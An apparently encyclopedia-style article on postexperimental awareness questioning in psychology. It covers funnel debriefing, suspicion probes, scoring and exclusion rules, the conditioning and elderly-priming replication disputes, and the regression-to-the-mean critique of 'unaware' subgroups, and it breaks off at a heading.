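# Funnel Debriefing and Suspicion Probes: Finding Out Whether People Noticed an Attempt to Influence Them

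## What funnel debriefing and suspicion probes are

Funnel debriefing is a way of questioning people after an experiment to find out whether they noticed something the researchers had kept from them. The questions start general and become more specific, so that hints in later questions cannot influence earlier answers. A suspicion probe is usually shorter and consists of one or more questions about whether participants suspected that the researchers had misled them. Both are forms of postexperimental inquiry, the broad term for any questioning about what participants noticed, suspected or knew.

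Psychologists use these tools mostly in studies with a hidden treatment, which is whatever the experimenter varies without telling participants. They hide it because people who know what a study is about may change their behaviour, and the results may then not hold outside the laboratory, as Barrett, Neuberg and Luce (2023) explain in *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*. The name "funnel debriefing" is a little misleading, because debriefing in research normally means telling participants the truth about the study. Researchers do that after asking the questions, because someone who has already heard the truth cannot easily separate what they suspected from what they have just learned.

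Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, describe a typical session. A student at the University of California, San Diego, sat in a private room and drew a folded word-search puzzle from a cardboard box. The puzzle had thirteen words to find. For about half of the students, seven of these words related to achievement (win, compete, succeed, strive, attain, achieve, master). The other students had words such as ranch, carpet and shampoo instead. Each student then had ten minutes to find as many words as possible in three more puzzles, on bugs, colours and food. The researchers were repeating a 2001 experiment in which achievement words had seemed to raise scores on the later puzzles. Psychologists call this priming, in which a brief exposure to words or pictures changes a later response.

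Afterwards the students filled in a "funnel debriefing" questionnaire. It first checked that they had understood the instructions, then asked what they thought the experiment was about and whether one task might have affected another. Finally, it required them to guess how the first puzzle could have been related to the later ones. The students then read a sheet explaining the experiment's purpose. Three of the 106 students had worked out the hypothesis, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The achievement words had no detectable effect. Students who saw them found 17.8 words on average, against 19.4 in the other group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

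### A funnel, question by question

A fuller funnel for the same session might run like this:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the session seem odd or confusing?
3. Do you think the tasks were related? If so, how?
4. Did anything in one task affect what you did in another?
5. Did you notice anything about the words in the first puzzle? Did you notice that many of them had to do with achievement?

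The opening question reveals very little, so a student who names the hypothesis here has almost certainly thought of it without help. Its weakness is that people answer it as they understand it, so a student who saw the achievement words but didn't think they were important will probably say the study was about puzzles.

Asking participants whether anything seemed odd brings out suspicions they would not connect with the study's purpose, such as that a fellow participant was speaking from a script. But the question also suggests that there may have been something odd to find, so any suspicion they report from then on is partly prompted.

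The two questions about the tasks are common. *The Effects of General System Justification on Corruption Perception and Intent* asked participants about the experiment's purpose, then whether the tasks were related, then whether their behaviour in one had influenced their behaviour in another. The order matters because a person can see that two tasks are related and still deny that either changed what they did. But a cover story often presents the tasks as separate, so asking whether they were related suggests that the story was false, and may lead participants who had never linked the tasks to do so when asked.

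A question that names the feature itself is the easiest to answer, and it picks up people who noticed something but thought it too trivial to mention. Its answers are also the hardest to interpret, because saying "yes" takes no effort and the question has told the participant what there was to notice. The fifth question above therefore has an open half before the half that names achievement. Some studies ask for more detail at this stage. *Enhancing activation in the right temporoparietal junction using theta-burst stimulation* asked whether participants had noticed particular gestures by a confederate (someone who works for the experimenter while posing as a participant), and whether they had noticed themselves making the same gestures. Others, such as *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ask people who noticed something why they kept quiet at the time.

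Every question teaches the participant something, so a researcher needs to record the step at which each answer came. Timing within the session matters too. *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities* put awareness questions to 78 people twice, in a priming study that used words with more than one meaning. After the first task, two people mentioned the ambiguity and nobody mentioned priming. After the final test, ten mentioned ambiguity, eight priming and four both. Either the additional task or having already answered the questions once could explain the rise.

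The standard description of the procedure is Bargh and Chartrand's practical guide to priming research, published in 2000 and in a later edition as *The Mind in the Middle* (2014). The procedure is older than the guide, since a 1996 priming experiment used a "contingency awareness funnel debriefing" modelled on work by Page from 1969. *Priming effect* reproduces that experiment's method section.

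The argument for starting with general questions goes back further still, to Orne (1962), a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, he argued that participants want the study to succeed, look for its purpose and try to be a "good subject", rather than just responding to what the experimenter does to them. He called all the cues that convey the hypothesis to them "demand characteristics". These include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test twice, with some treatment in between, can see that the experimenter expects a change.

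Orne saw that the questions asked after an experiment are subject to the same pressure. Participants know that knowing too much may disqualify them, and experimenters do not want to lose data. Both therefore have a reason to avoid discussing what the participant knew, which Orne called a "pact of ignorance". He gave an example of a bad question from an experiment on group pressure: "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" He recommended starting with an open question about the experiment's purpose, asking specific questions "only much later", and using an interviewer who does not know how the participant behaved.

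Orne also told interviewers to refuse "I don't know" and press for a guess. He reported that, when pressed, the overwhelming majority of students had definite hypotheses. This is harder to accept as it stands, because a student pressed to guess may produce an idea that played no part in the session, or may work backwards from their own behaviour, an objection Orne raised himself. To address it, he showed the materials and procedure to other people from the same population, without letting them do the tasks, and asked them what the experiment was for. If they can tell, the cues alone are enough to convey the hypothesis.

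### The different things a person may be aware of

"Was the participant aware?" is an incomplete question until one says of what. At least six things need separating:

- **The stimulus.** The student noticed that the first puzzle contained many words about achievement.
- **The pairing.** Contingency awareness means knowing which events went together in an experiment, or which responses brought a reward.
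- **The influence.** Influence awareness is the belief that a particular stimulus or message changed one's own response.
- **The hypothesis.** Hypothesis awareness means knowing or guessing what the researchers expected to find.
- **The deception.** The participant suspects that something the experimenter said was untrue. In a second experiment Harris and colleagues told students that the tasks were unrelated, and a student might have doubted it.
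- **The intent.** The participant recognises that someone is trying to change what they do or think. A shopper can be quite sure that a salesman wants to sell a car without being able to name the remark that worked.

*Behavioral and electrodermal data on implicit nocebo conditioning* describes a pain experiment that shows how much these can differ. Participants looked at pictures and received electric shocks, and the researchers wanted to know whether anyone had linked the strength of the shock to whether a black figure in the background was symmetrical. The pictures were in plain view, so everyone was aware of them in the ordinary sense. When asked what the study was about, 33 participants (about 70%) said it concerned the effect of looking at pictures on pain, which is close to the hypothesis but leaves out the pairing. Seven others suspected some sort of conditioning but could not say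 what it consisted of. The researchers then had to ask whether the pictures were related to the shocks, and after that to present the possible rules to participants one by one.

People can likewise be aware of a stimulus without being aware of its influence on them. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) found that participants picked the picture that matched a hidden theme more often than chance, but 95% denied any link with their own behaviour.

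Influence awareness also differs from the other kinds because a person can sincerely report it and be wrong. Harris and colleagues found no effect of the achievement words, so a student who said the words had spurred them on would probably have been mistaken. A denial would probably have been correct, and denials are evidence of unnoticed influence only when there was an influence to notice.

Hypothesis awareness causes a different problem, because it can produce the result by itself. In one of his early studies, Orne found the predicted effect only among participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

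### Scoring the answers and using them

Researchers have to decide which open answers count as evidence of awareness. The simplest method is a yes-or-no rule. In the study of ambiguous words, researchers counted participants as aware if they mentioned either the ambiguity or the priming in any answer. This classified 23 people as aware and 55 as unaware. The researchers chose a broad rule because they wanted to be confident that the people in the unaware group really were unaware.

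Graded scales keep more of the information. In one series of deception experiments, two trained raters scored each participant's answers from 1 (no awareness) to 5 (complete awareness), and a third rater settled disagreements. The two raters didn't know which condition the participant had been in, because a rater who knows there was something to notice is more likely to read awareness into a vague remark. In *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* (Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues, 2017), two people also reviewed the answers independently. Participants expected either to play with puppies or to lead a group, and meanwhile took part in economic games that they believed were a separate experiment. The researchers used both a lenient and a strict exclusion rule to decide which participants counted as aware or suspicious and should be dropped from the analysis. The main results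 remained after they excluded participants who had shown some insight into the purpose.

Any rule for classifying participants can miss aware people or misclassify unaware ones. The hit rate is the share identified as aware among people who noticed or knew something. The false-alarm rate is the share identified as aware among people who had nothing to notice or noticed nothing. Suppose 20 of 100 participants noticed the treatment, and the questions identify 12 of them as aware, along with 8 of the other 80. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The researcher counts 20 aware people, which is the correct total, but 8 of them noticed nothing, and 8 people who did notice are classified as unaware.

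Pressing people to guess, as Orne advised, should raise both rates, while requiring a precise, unprompted answer should lower them. To measure the hit rate, a researcher must know independently who knew the secret, for instance by having a confederate tell participants the secret beforehand. In experiments that did this, many informed participants did not admit knowing it.

Researchers put the scores to three main uses, and the two errors do different damage in each.

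Researchers most often use the answers to exclude suspicious participants. If a probe wrongly flags someone, the study loses a good participant, and if it misses someone, the analysis includes a person who may have been acting on the hypothesis. Exclusion also assumes that people who report suspicion behaved differently, but several studies mentioned in *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* found that suspicious participants behaved as though the deception had worked. Some psychologists would stop excluding people for reported suspicion until someone validates the probes.

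Researchers can also use the probes to analyse aware and unaware participants separately, or to check whether the treatment changed awareness. In the study with the confederate's gestures, some participants received real magnetic stimulation of the brain and others a sham version, and the researchers compared how often the two groups had noticed the gestures. Misclassifying some aware participants as unaware and some unaware participants as aware tends to make the groups in such comparisons look more alike than they are.

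The most ambitious use is to support a claim that an influence was unconscious. The researcher shows that the effect persists among people who count as unaware, as it did among the 55 in the study of ambiguous words. This argument depends on the hit rate, because if the questions miss a large share of those who noticed, the "unaware" group will include them, and they may be producing the effect. A broad scoring rule helps, but it can be applied only to what participants chose to write down.

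### How common the tools are

A survey sent through the mailing list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology drew replies from 77 researchers who use deception. Only two reported no postexperimental inquiry. About 55% described a funnel, 13% asked only what participants thought the study was about, and 21% asked both that and whether anything had seemed strange. Most (84%) asked before debriefing, and 57% had the experimenter conduct the inquiry as an interview, the format in which Orne's pact of ignorance is most likely to arise. When a participant showed full awareness, 58% discarded the data, but only 8% did so for suspicion alone.

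Barrett, Neuberg and Luce examined 1,130 studies published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* between 2000 and 2022, and the Association for Psychological Science summarises their findings in *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* Of these studies, 75% used deception and 12% reported a suspicion probe. Of the roughly 136 studies that reported a probe, 77% gave its results and 30% discussed how the researchers had scored it. Among the studies that used deception, 13% reported a probe, down from 31% in the journal's 1979 volume.

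Two other counts gave similar results. Chester and Lasko (2020), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 experimental treatments from the journal's 2017 issues, and according to the Association for Psychological Science a suspicion probe followed 31 of them, or 9%. Five of those probes led to exclusions, but the published articles never explained why those participants counted as suspicious enough to remove. Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, examined 176 studies from the same journal and 170 from *Psychological Science*, and found that most reported no probe even when the researchers had actively misled participants.

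The gap between surveys and journals is probably due partly to who answers surveys. About 1,900 people were on the mailing list, and researchers who take postexperimental questions seriously had more reason to reply. Surveys also record researchers' usual habits, while reviews count individual studies, so someone who occasionally probes for suspicion can truthfully report using probes and still publish many studies without one. One of the 77 used the inquiry only in the early stages of a project, which might not be mentioned in the final article.

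Those differences are unlikely to account for all of it. Barrett and colleagues had surveyed 147 members of the same society in 2000, and 52% of those who used deception said they also used suspicion probes, four times the rate in the journal. They suggest that either respondents exaggerated or researchers use probes without reporting them. The second explanation fits better, because the articles that do mention a probe give little detail about it, which suggests that authors consider probes too minor to describe. When an article mentions no probe, readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers used one.

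## Conditioning experiments in which closer questioning found more awareness

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether conditioning experiments show unconscious influence. In these experiments, people's responses change because they are rewarded or because two things repeatedly appear together. Several experiments seemed to show that people could learn without noticing these connections, that is, without contingency awareness. When other researchers asked more detailed questions, or counted vaguer answers as awareness, they found more people who had noticed something, and the rest showed little or no effect.

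### Plural nouns and a murmur of approval

One of the earliest disputes concerned an experiment that Joel Greenspoon published in *The Reinforcing Effect of Two Spoken Sounds on the Frequency of Two Responses* (1955). He asked people to say words in no particular order and murmured "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They began to say plural nouns more often. According to a follow-up study, *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, Greenspoon found that participants could report neither the murmur nor the change in their behaviour. This suggested that approval could change what people said without their knowing it, much as food makes a rat press a lever more often.

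But people who cannot report these things may still have had an idea of what the experimenter wanted. Dulany (1961), in *Hypotheses and Habits in Verbal "Operant Conditioning"*, argued that participants were following their own hypotheses, such as that they should stay within one category of things. Suppose someone says "diamonds", hears the murmur, decides that the experimenter wants jewels, and carries on with "rubies" and "pearls". They say more plural nouns as a result, because people usually list jewels in the plural. If an interviewer later asks what the murmur meant, "you wanted me to name jewels" is the wrong answer, so the interviewer counts them as unaware, even though their conscious idea produced the effect.

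The interviewer in this example could ask excellent questions and still get the wrong result because the answers are scored incorrectly. A researcher who counts participants as aware only if they state the exact rule will miss everyone who had a different idea that happened to work.

Levin (1961) compared short and long interviews in *The Effects of Awareness on Verbal Conditioning*. People who seemed unaware in the short interview still showed a conditioning effect. A longer interview with more specific questions revealed that some of them had noticed the link. When Levin separated them from the rest, the effect disappeared among those who remained.

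A long interview can also suggest the answer to participants, so *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* describes an experiment that used an objective test of awareness instead. In this common variant of the task, participants make up sentences and the experimenter approves of some types and not others. Only the aware participants improved, and those given more trials did no better. The second result counts against the idea that approval strengthens a habit automatically, because more approval should then have strengthened it further.

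### Pleasant and unpleasant words

Staats and Staats (1958), in *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning*, applied the same idea to likes and dislikes. They told participants that the study was about learning two lists of words at once. Participants repeatedly saw six words, such as names, on a screen, and heard a different word after each one. One of the six always came before pleasant words such as "beautiful" and "healthy", and another before unpleasant ones such as "ugly" and "sick". Participants later rated the word paired with pleasant words as more pleasant. They also wrote down what they thought the experiment was for, and the researchers dropped anyone who mentioned the relationship between the lists. Staats and Staats concluded that participants had learned the attitudes without awareness.

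Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, suspected that participants had simply given the ratings they thought the experimenter wanted. In interviews for an earlier study, one woman had told him that she didn't dislike the name Bill, which was her husband's, but "for purposes of this experiment, I marked Bill bad". She had both contingency awareness and hypothesis awareness, and Page thought that hypothesis awareness changed the ratings. Someone who notices the pairing but doesn't see what the ratings are for has no reason to adjust them.

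He repeated the experiment with 288 psychology students at the University of Nebraska, using the nonsense syllables "yof" and "wuh" in place of names. Each syllable came before a pleasant or an unpleasant word 18 times. The students rated the syllables, and then tried to write down the spoken words that had gone with each one. Finally they filled in a booklet with 17 questions, one to a page. The questions covered these points in turn:

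- what the experiment was for, and whether the student had ever suspected a different purpose
- whether the student had noticed any link between the syllables and the spoken words, and at what stage
- what the rating scales seemed to be for, how the student had chosen the ratings, and whether the experimenter might have expected particular ones
- which syllable had gone with pleasant words and which with unpleasant words, how certain the student was, and whether the student had known this during the experiment
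- whether the student had been aware of the pairing, which the question now described outright
- whether the student had tried to resist the influence or to "mark the right answers"

Page thought people were unlikely to say they had seen through an experiment unless someone asked carefully. Two judges read each booklet as a whole. To count as aware of the pairing, a student had to identify at least one of the two syllables correctly and confidently, and say they had known it during the experiment. The judges disagreed about only 5 of the 288 students. They found it harder to decide who had worked out what the experimenter expected, and disagreed about 20.

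The ratings gave each student a score from −6 to +6, with zero meaning no effect. The average was 1.37, so Page had reproduced the original result. But the effect came entirely from 86 students who knew what the experimenter expected and went along with it. They averaged 4.6, which is enough to produce the average for all 288 even if everyone else scored zero. Students who were unaware of the pairing averaged −0.02. Another 18 had noticed the pairing but hadn't worked out what ratings the experimenter expected in time for it to matter, and they averaged 0.11. The seven students who said they had resisted also showed no effect.

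Two other results supported Page's explanation. Students who took part late in the semester, after weeks of psychology classes, averaged 1.80, against 0.94 for those who took part at the start. A psychology course could well help students guess the purpose of an experiment, but there is no obvious reason it would make them easier to condition. Page also made the pairing harder to spot by adding neutral syllables to the list. With two or four extra syllables the average was about 1.7, and with ten it fell to 0.66, although "yof" and "wuh" still had 18 pairings each. The second result is weaker evidence, since a longer list might also interfere with conditioning.

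Staats replied that questioning can produce the awareness, and parts of Page's procedure are open to that objection. He asked students to write down the spoken words that went with each syllable, which told them there were links to find. He did ask repeatedly when they had noticed the pairing, but someone who has just worked it out may believe they knew it all along. Page's judges also read the students' explanations of how they had chosen their ratings, which could have shown them the behaviour that awareness was supposed to explain.

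The questions can't have caused the ratings, which came first, but they could have helped students whose feelings had already changed to work out why. Page recognised that a correlation between awareness and ratings would fit either order of events, so he asked about timing. His best evidence against Staats's explanation is that the unaware students' scores averaged almost exactly zero. If conditioning had worked without awareness and the questions had then prompted people to notice the pairing, some conditioned students should still have failed to notice it, and their positive scores would have raised the unaware group's average. For the average to be that close to zero, the questions would have had to alert nearly every student the pairings had affected.

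### The surveillance task

Olson and Fazio (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, hid the pairings better. In their "surveillance task", participants act as security guards and watch a stream of pictures and words for particular targets. Among the items they can ignore, one Pokémon character always appears with something positive and another with something negative. People who did not report the pairings afterwards still preferred the character paired with positive things. The effect was small, at 0.27 standard deviations, but hundreds of later publications cited the study, and some researchers based theories of attitudes on it.

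Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated the experiment with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories, including Olson's. Olson and Fazio approved the procedure. Each item stayed on screen for 1.5 seconds, and each of the two characters appeared 20 times with positive or negative words and images. Participants then filled in two unrelated questionnaires, repeatedly chose which of two pictures they preferred, and answered the awareness questions.

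Participants first answered the awareness questions from 2001, which were whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary in how the words and pictures appeared, and whether they had noticed anything systematic about which ones appeared together. Later questions were much more direct. Participants were told that, for some people in the study, one character had always appeared with positive things and another with negative things, and were asked whether this had happened to them. They then had to say which character was which, and whether they were certain, fairly confident or guessing.

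The researchers had registered four exclusion rules before collecting the data. Each rule produced a different group of "unaware" people from the same experiment. In the table, the effect is the average preference in standard deviations (Hedges's g), with its 95% confidence interval.

| Exclusion rule | Who counts as aware | Removed, of 1,450 | Left | Effect among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
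| Original open-answer rule | People who correctly describe both pairings in their open answers, in the view of both raters | 110 (8%) | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| Broad open-answer rule | People who mention any systematic pairing in their open answers | 443 (31%) | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Yes-or-no rule | People who say that the pairing happened in their case | 695 (48%) | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
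| Naming rule | People who say yes and also identify both characters correctly, without guessing | 390 (27%) | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |

The percentages are of the 1,450 people who remained after the researchers removed 28 for making an unusual number of errors in the task. The effect was statistically significant only under the original rule, and even then it was less than half the size of the 2001 effect.

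The original rule is very strict. It counts people as unaware if they described only one of the pairings, mixed up the two characters, or noticed that certain things went together but didn't say that some were pleasant and others unpleasant. The yes-or-no rule is too lenient. About 300 people said yes but couldn't confidently identify both characters. Some of them had probably noticed a pattern without remembering the details, while others may have agreed because the question had just described the pattern.

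*Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several researchers who had worked on the replication, looked at the 333 people whom the two open-answer rules classified differently. These "partially aware" people had mentioned some pairing but not both correctly. Their preference averaged 0.36, about the same as the 0.31 among the 110 fully aware people. Among the 1,007 who mentioned no pairing, it was 0.05. Combining the partially aware group with those 1,007 gives an average of about 0.13, nearly the whole effect that the original rule had attributed to unaware people.

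In a response printed with the replication, however, Olson and Fazio called it "an unqualified replication". They pointed out that the effect under the original rule went in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories, and that the four effect sizes did not differ significantly from one another. Kurdi and colleagues answered that comparing the four effect sizes is misleading because the groups overlap. All 1,007 people left under the broad open-answer rule are also among the 1,340 left under the original one. When Kurdi and colleagues compared the fully aware, partially aware and unaware people as separate groups, the effects did differ significantly.

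Olson and Fazio's other objection is harder to dismiss. Someone who has come to like a character without knowing why may use that liking to guess that it appeared with positive things. Excluding people who correctly identify the characters would then remove some whom the pairings had influenced unconsciously, and make a real effect look smaller. Requiring more than a guess reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a strong liking can make someone confident in their answer.

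The same worry applies to Kurdi and colleagues' strictest test, which removed anyone whom at least one of the four rules classified as aware. This left 665 people and an effect of 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.10. They argued that wrongly removing some unaware people does little harm as long as enough participants remain. That is true if the mistakes are random, but not if people who were influenced are more likely to be removed. The broad open-answer rule never asks participants to choose between the characters, so it gives the most useful estimate. That estimate, 0.05, is compatible with no effect or a very small one.

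The rules also gave inconsistent results for individual people. If the only difference were that some rules were stricter than others, anyone classified as aware under a strict rule would also be aware under a looser one, but 47.5% of participants broke this pattern at least once. Under the broad open-answer rule, the share of people classified as aware ranged from 15% to 74% across laboratories, although all of them used the same program and materials. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the participants, but raters had to score the open answers by hand, and the questions were vague enough for people to understand them differently. For example, someone might well notice the pairings and not consider them "out of the ordinary".

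### Why a noisy test leaves aware people in the "unaware" group

Errors of this kind do not simply cancel out. In *Regressive research*, a critique of methods for studying unconscious processes, Shanks (2016) explains why selecting people by their low awareness scores can create an apparent unconscious effect.

Suppose 100 people take part in an experiment and 40 of them notice the pairing. Those 40 each shift their ratings by 10 points and the other 60 don't shift theirs at all, so nobody is influenced without noticing. The researcher's questions have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the researcher classifies 28 of the 40 people who noticed, and 3 of the 60 who didn't, as aware. The researcher removes these 31 people and analyses the other 69 as the unaware group. But 12 of the 69 did notice, and their shifts total 120 points, so the group's average shift is about 1.7 points.

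A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in this false result, because the share of aware people in the group would stay the same. Better questions reduce the error. With a hit rate of 90%, only 4 aware people remain in a group of 61, and the average shift falls to about 0.7. It reaches zero only when the questions identify every aware person. This is one possible explanation for why the effect in the experiments above shrank as researchers identified more of the aware people.

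Shanks makes the point for awareness scores on a continuous scale, where it follows from regression to the mean. Any score combines what a person really knows with some error, for example because they forgot something or misread a question. The people with the lowest scores are disproportionately those whose errors pushed them down, so on average they know more than their scores suggest. Their results on the other measure in the experiment will usually be closer to average than their awareness scores are. If both measures are expressed in standard deviations from their means, the best prediction is:

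predicted performance = r × awareness score

If the correlation (r) between awareness and performance is 0.28, someone who scores 1.3 standard deviations below the mean on awareness should be only about 0.36 standard deviations below the mean on performance. If average performance is well above zero, this person's performance will probably be above zero too.

Shanks illustrated this with 200 simulated participants, whose performance scores averaged 101 and could represent an effect on reaction time in milliseconds. He then selected those with an awareness score of zero or below, as a researcher looking for unconscious effects would. Their performance averaged 64, with a confidence interval from 43 to 85. A researcher could easily publish that result as evidence of unconscious learning, even though selecting participants on an imperfect measure is enough to produce it.

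Many real studies make the problem worse by setting a generous cutoff for unawareness. Shanks describes an experiment by Clark and Squire in which a tone or a burst of noise signalled a puff of air to the eye, and participants learned to blink in advance. Afterwards they answered 17 questions about how the sounds and the air puffs were related. The researchers classified everyone with 12 or fewer correct answers as unaware, so a participant could get most of the questions right and still count as having learned unconsciously.

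The errors also aren't always random. *Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) describes a case in which participants who had uncovered a deception denied any suspicion even when the experimenter asked three times. If people have a reason to keep quiet, repeating a question doesn't necessarily identify more of those who noticed.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a particular result comes from regression to the mean. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, used simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated the problem. A reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection in Studies on Unconscious Processing*, defended his warning. In a 2025 conference talk, Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer went further and called post hoc data selection a "sampling fallacy".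 The disagreement matters most when a researcher is estimating the size of an unconscious effect. None of the conditioning experiments above independently measured the hit rate of its questions, so nobody knows how many aware people remained in the unaware groups.

Researchers can avoid selecting people afterwards by controlling what participants are able to notice. They can show the paired pictures very briefly, place them away from the centre of vision, or give participants a demanding second task during the learning phase. Kurdi and colleagues report that such experiments have largely failed to find changes in liking when people could not consciously take in the pairings.

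## The elderly-priming experiments and two ways of testing awareness

In the conditioning experiments, the number of people who seemed aware depended on how closely researchers questioned them. Results also depend on whether people have to come up with the answer themselves or can pick it from a set. Researchers have used both kinds of question to test one of psychology's best-known claims of unconscious influence, that reading words about old age makes students walk more slowly.

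### The walk down the corridor

Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported the effect in 1996, after running the same experiment twice with 30 New York University students each time. They told the students the study was about language proficiency. Each student made a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five jumbled words. One version of the task included words associated with old people, such as Florida, bingo, wrinkle, grey and retired. The other had words like thirsty, clean and private instead. The researchers left out references to slowness because they wanted to know whether the idea of old age alone would slow people down.

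When a student had finished, the experimenter thanked them and mentioned that the elevator was down the hall. A confederate sat in the corridor, pretending to wait for a professor, and used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's walk over the first 9.75 metres. In both experiments, students who had read the old-age words took about a second (roughly 13%) longer than the others.

The experimenter caught up with each student near the elevator and asked informally whether the sentences might have affected them, and whether they had known that some of the words related to old people. None of them had noticed the theme or believed that the words had affected them. Bargh and colleagues then tested awareness more formally in a separate group of 19 students. These students did one version of the sentence task and immediately answered a funnel questionnaire modelled on Page's, without taking the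 timed walk. The questions covered:

- what the study was for, and whether the student had suspected a different purpose
- whether the words had any relation to one another
- how the words could have influenced the student's behaviour
- which direction the influence would have taken, if the experimenter had intended one
- what the words could have related to, if anything
- whether the student had suspected or noticed any connection with age

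Only one of the 19 showed any awareness that the words were connected with old people, and that student could not say how they might have affected anyone's behaviour. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had slowed the walkers without their knowing it.

The one-in-19 result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned these students to the two versions, so probably only about half had anything to notice. If ten students read the old-age words and one noticed the theme, the true share of such students who would notice it could be as high as about 45%, even if the questions identified everyone who noticed. These students also never took the timed walk, so nobody could check whether the ones who noticed the theme were the ones who slowed down.

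### Faster experimenters, slower experimenters

*Behavioral Priming*, the 2012 article by researchers in Brussels, describes two attempts to repeat the experiment. In the first, which involved 120 students, the researchers used infrared sensors hidden in the corridor instead of a stopwatch. They adapted the words to French, partly by asking 80 people which adjectives they associated with old age. The four experimenters did not know about the original study, and students took the task out of an envelope themselves so that the experimenter would not see which version they had.

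For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 50 more students and misled ten experimenters. In an hour's briefing, they led half of them to expect that the old-age words would make people walk slowly, and the other half to expect that the words would make people walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was a confederate who walked as the experimenter expected. The researchers made it obvious to the experimenters which students had read the old-age words. They also told the experimenters that the sensors were unreliable and asked them to time the walk with a stopwatch as well.

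| Experiment | Students | Timed by | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, first | 30 | Stopwatch | 8.28 s | 7.30 s |
| 1996, second | 30 | Stopwatch | 8.20 s | 7.23 s |
| 2012, first | 120 | Sensors | 6.27 s | 6.39 s |
| 2012, second, slow walking expected | 25 | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| | | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| 2012, second, fast walking expected | 25 | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
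| | | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

The old-age words made no detectable difference in the larger experiment. In the second, they seemed to slow students down only when the experimenter expected it. Experimenters who expected fast walking mistimed the old-age group with their stopwatches, recording them as faster when the sensors found no difference.

The Brussels researchers concluded that the words had some effect, but only in combination with the experimenter's expectations. They based this on the finding that when experimenters expected fast walking, the old-age group walked no faster than the neutral group. But the experimenters knew who had read which words, so those who expected slowness could have treated the two groups differently, and this could have produced the whole difference even if the words had no effect.

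In Science News' *The Hot and Cold of Priming* (2012), Bargh denied that experimenters had caused his result. He said they had known nothing about the study's aims and had never seen the sentences, which were in sealed envelopes. The 1996 article says the experimenter picked prepackaged tasks at random to avoid knowing which version a student had, a precaution the Brussels researchers overlooked. But it also says the experimenter explained the hypotheses to each student at the end, so he must have known the aims. The experimenter also went back into the room when the student had finished, and the Brussels researchers found that a glance at the sheet was enough to tell the versions apart.

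### Naming the theme and picking it out

The Brussels experimenters called students back before they reached the exit, pretending to have forgotten a final task, and asked them about the sentences. In the first experiment, nobody reported anything unusual. Four of the students who had read the old-age words (about 7%) said the sentences had to do with old people. The students then had to choose which of four pictures showed the kind of person the sentences might have been about: an athlete, an Arab, a disabled person or an elderly person. Students who had read the old-age words chose the elderly person more often than chance, while the others chose all four about equally often. The second experiment gave the same pattern.

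The article doesn't report how many students chose the elderly person. Its statistical test for the first experiment would fit a figure of about 45% in the old-age group, if 25% of the neutral group chose the same picture. Some of that 45% must have been lucky guesses. If k is the share of students who could really identify the theme, and the rest guessed evenly among the four pictures, then:

share choosing the elderly person = k + (1 − k) / 4

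Since 45% chose the elderly person, k is about 27%, or 16 of the 60 students. That is four times as many as mentioned old people in answering the open questions, but far too few to support the article's conclusion that most of the students were aware of the theme.

The open questions detected awareness in fewer people because they test recall. A student has to remember enough of the words to see what they have in common, describe the pattern, and decide it is worth mentioning. Someone who half-noticed that many sentences were about pensioners could fail at any of these steps. Stéphane Doyen, who led the Brussels study, told Science News that people may find such themes hard to express even when they are faintly aware of them.

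The pictures test recognition instead. They supply the possible themes, so the student only has to decide which fits best. A forced choice also prevents people from saying "nothing" when they have an idea but aren't confident about it. The 1996 funnel ended by asking directly about age, so those students didn't have to think of the theme themselves either, but anyone who was unsure could still say no.

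However, choosing the right picture doesn't show that a student noticed the theme while making the sentences. The picture of the elderly person might remind them of "bingo" and "grey", and they might make the connection only then. Or the picture might feel right because thirty words about old age have made the idea more familiar. In that case, the choice would itself be a priming effect, and counting it as awareness would treat evidence for unconscious influence as evidence against it. Olson and Fazio raised a similar objection about the surveillance task.

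A control group, like the students who read neutral words, lets researchers estimate how much of the primed group's score comes from guessing, but not which individuals guessed. Asking each student how confident they were and when they first noticed the theme, as Page did, would help to separate awareness during the task from guesses and late discoveries.

Another approach is to check whether people who do better on the awareness test also show a larger effect. *On the other side of the mirror* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2014) describes a study by Hepler and Albarracín that did this with words flashed on a screen. Participants went through a funnel debriefing, twice tried to pick out the flashed words from a list, and then chose which of two words had just appeared. They did poorly on both recognition tests, and those who did better on the forced choice did not show a larger priming effect.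 If awareness had been producing the effect, people with better scores should have shown larger effects, although an imprecise test could hide that relationship.

### Four requirements for an awareness test

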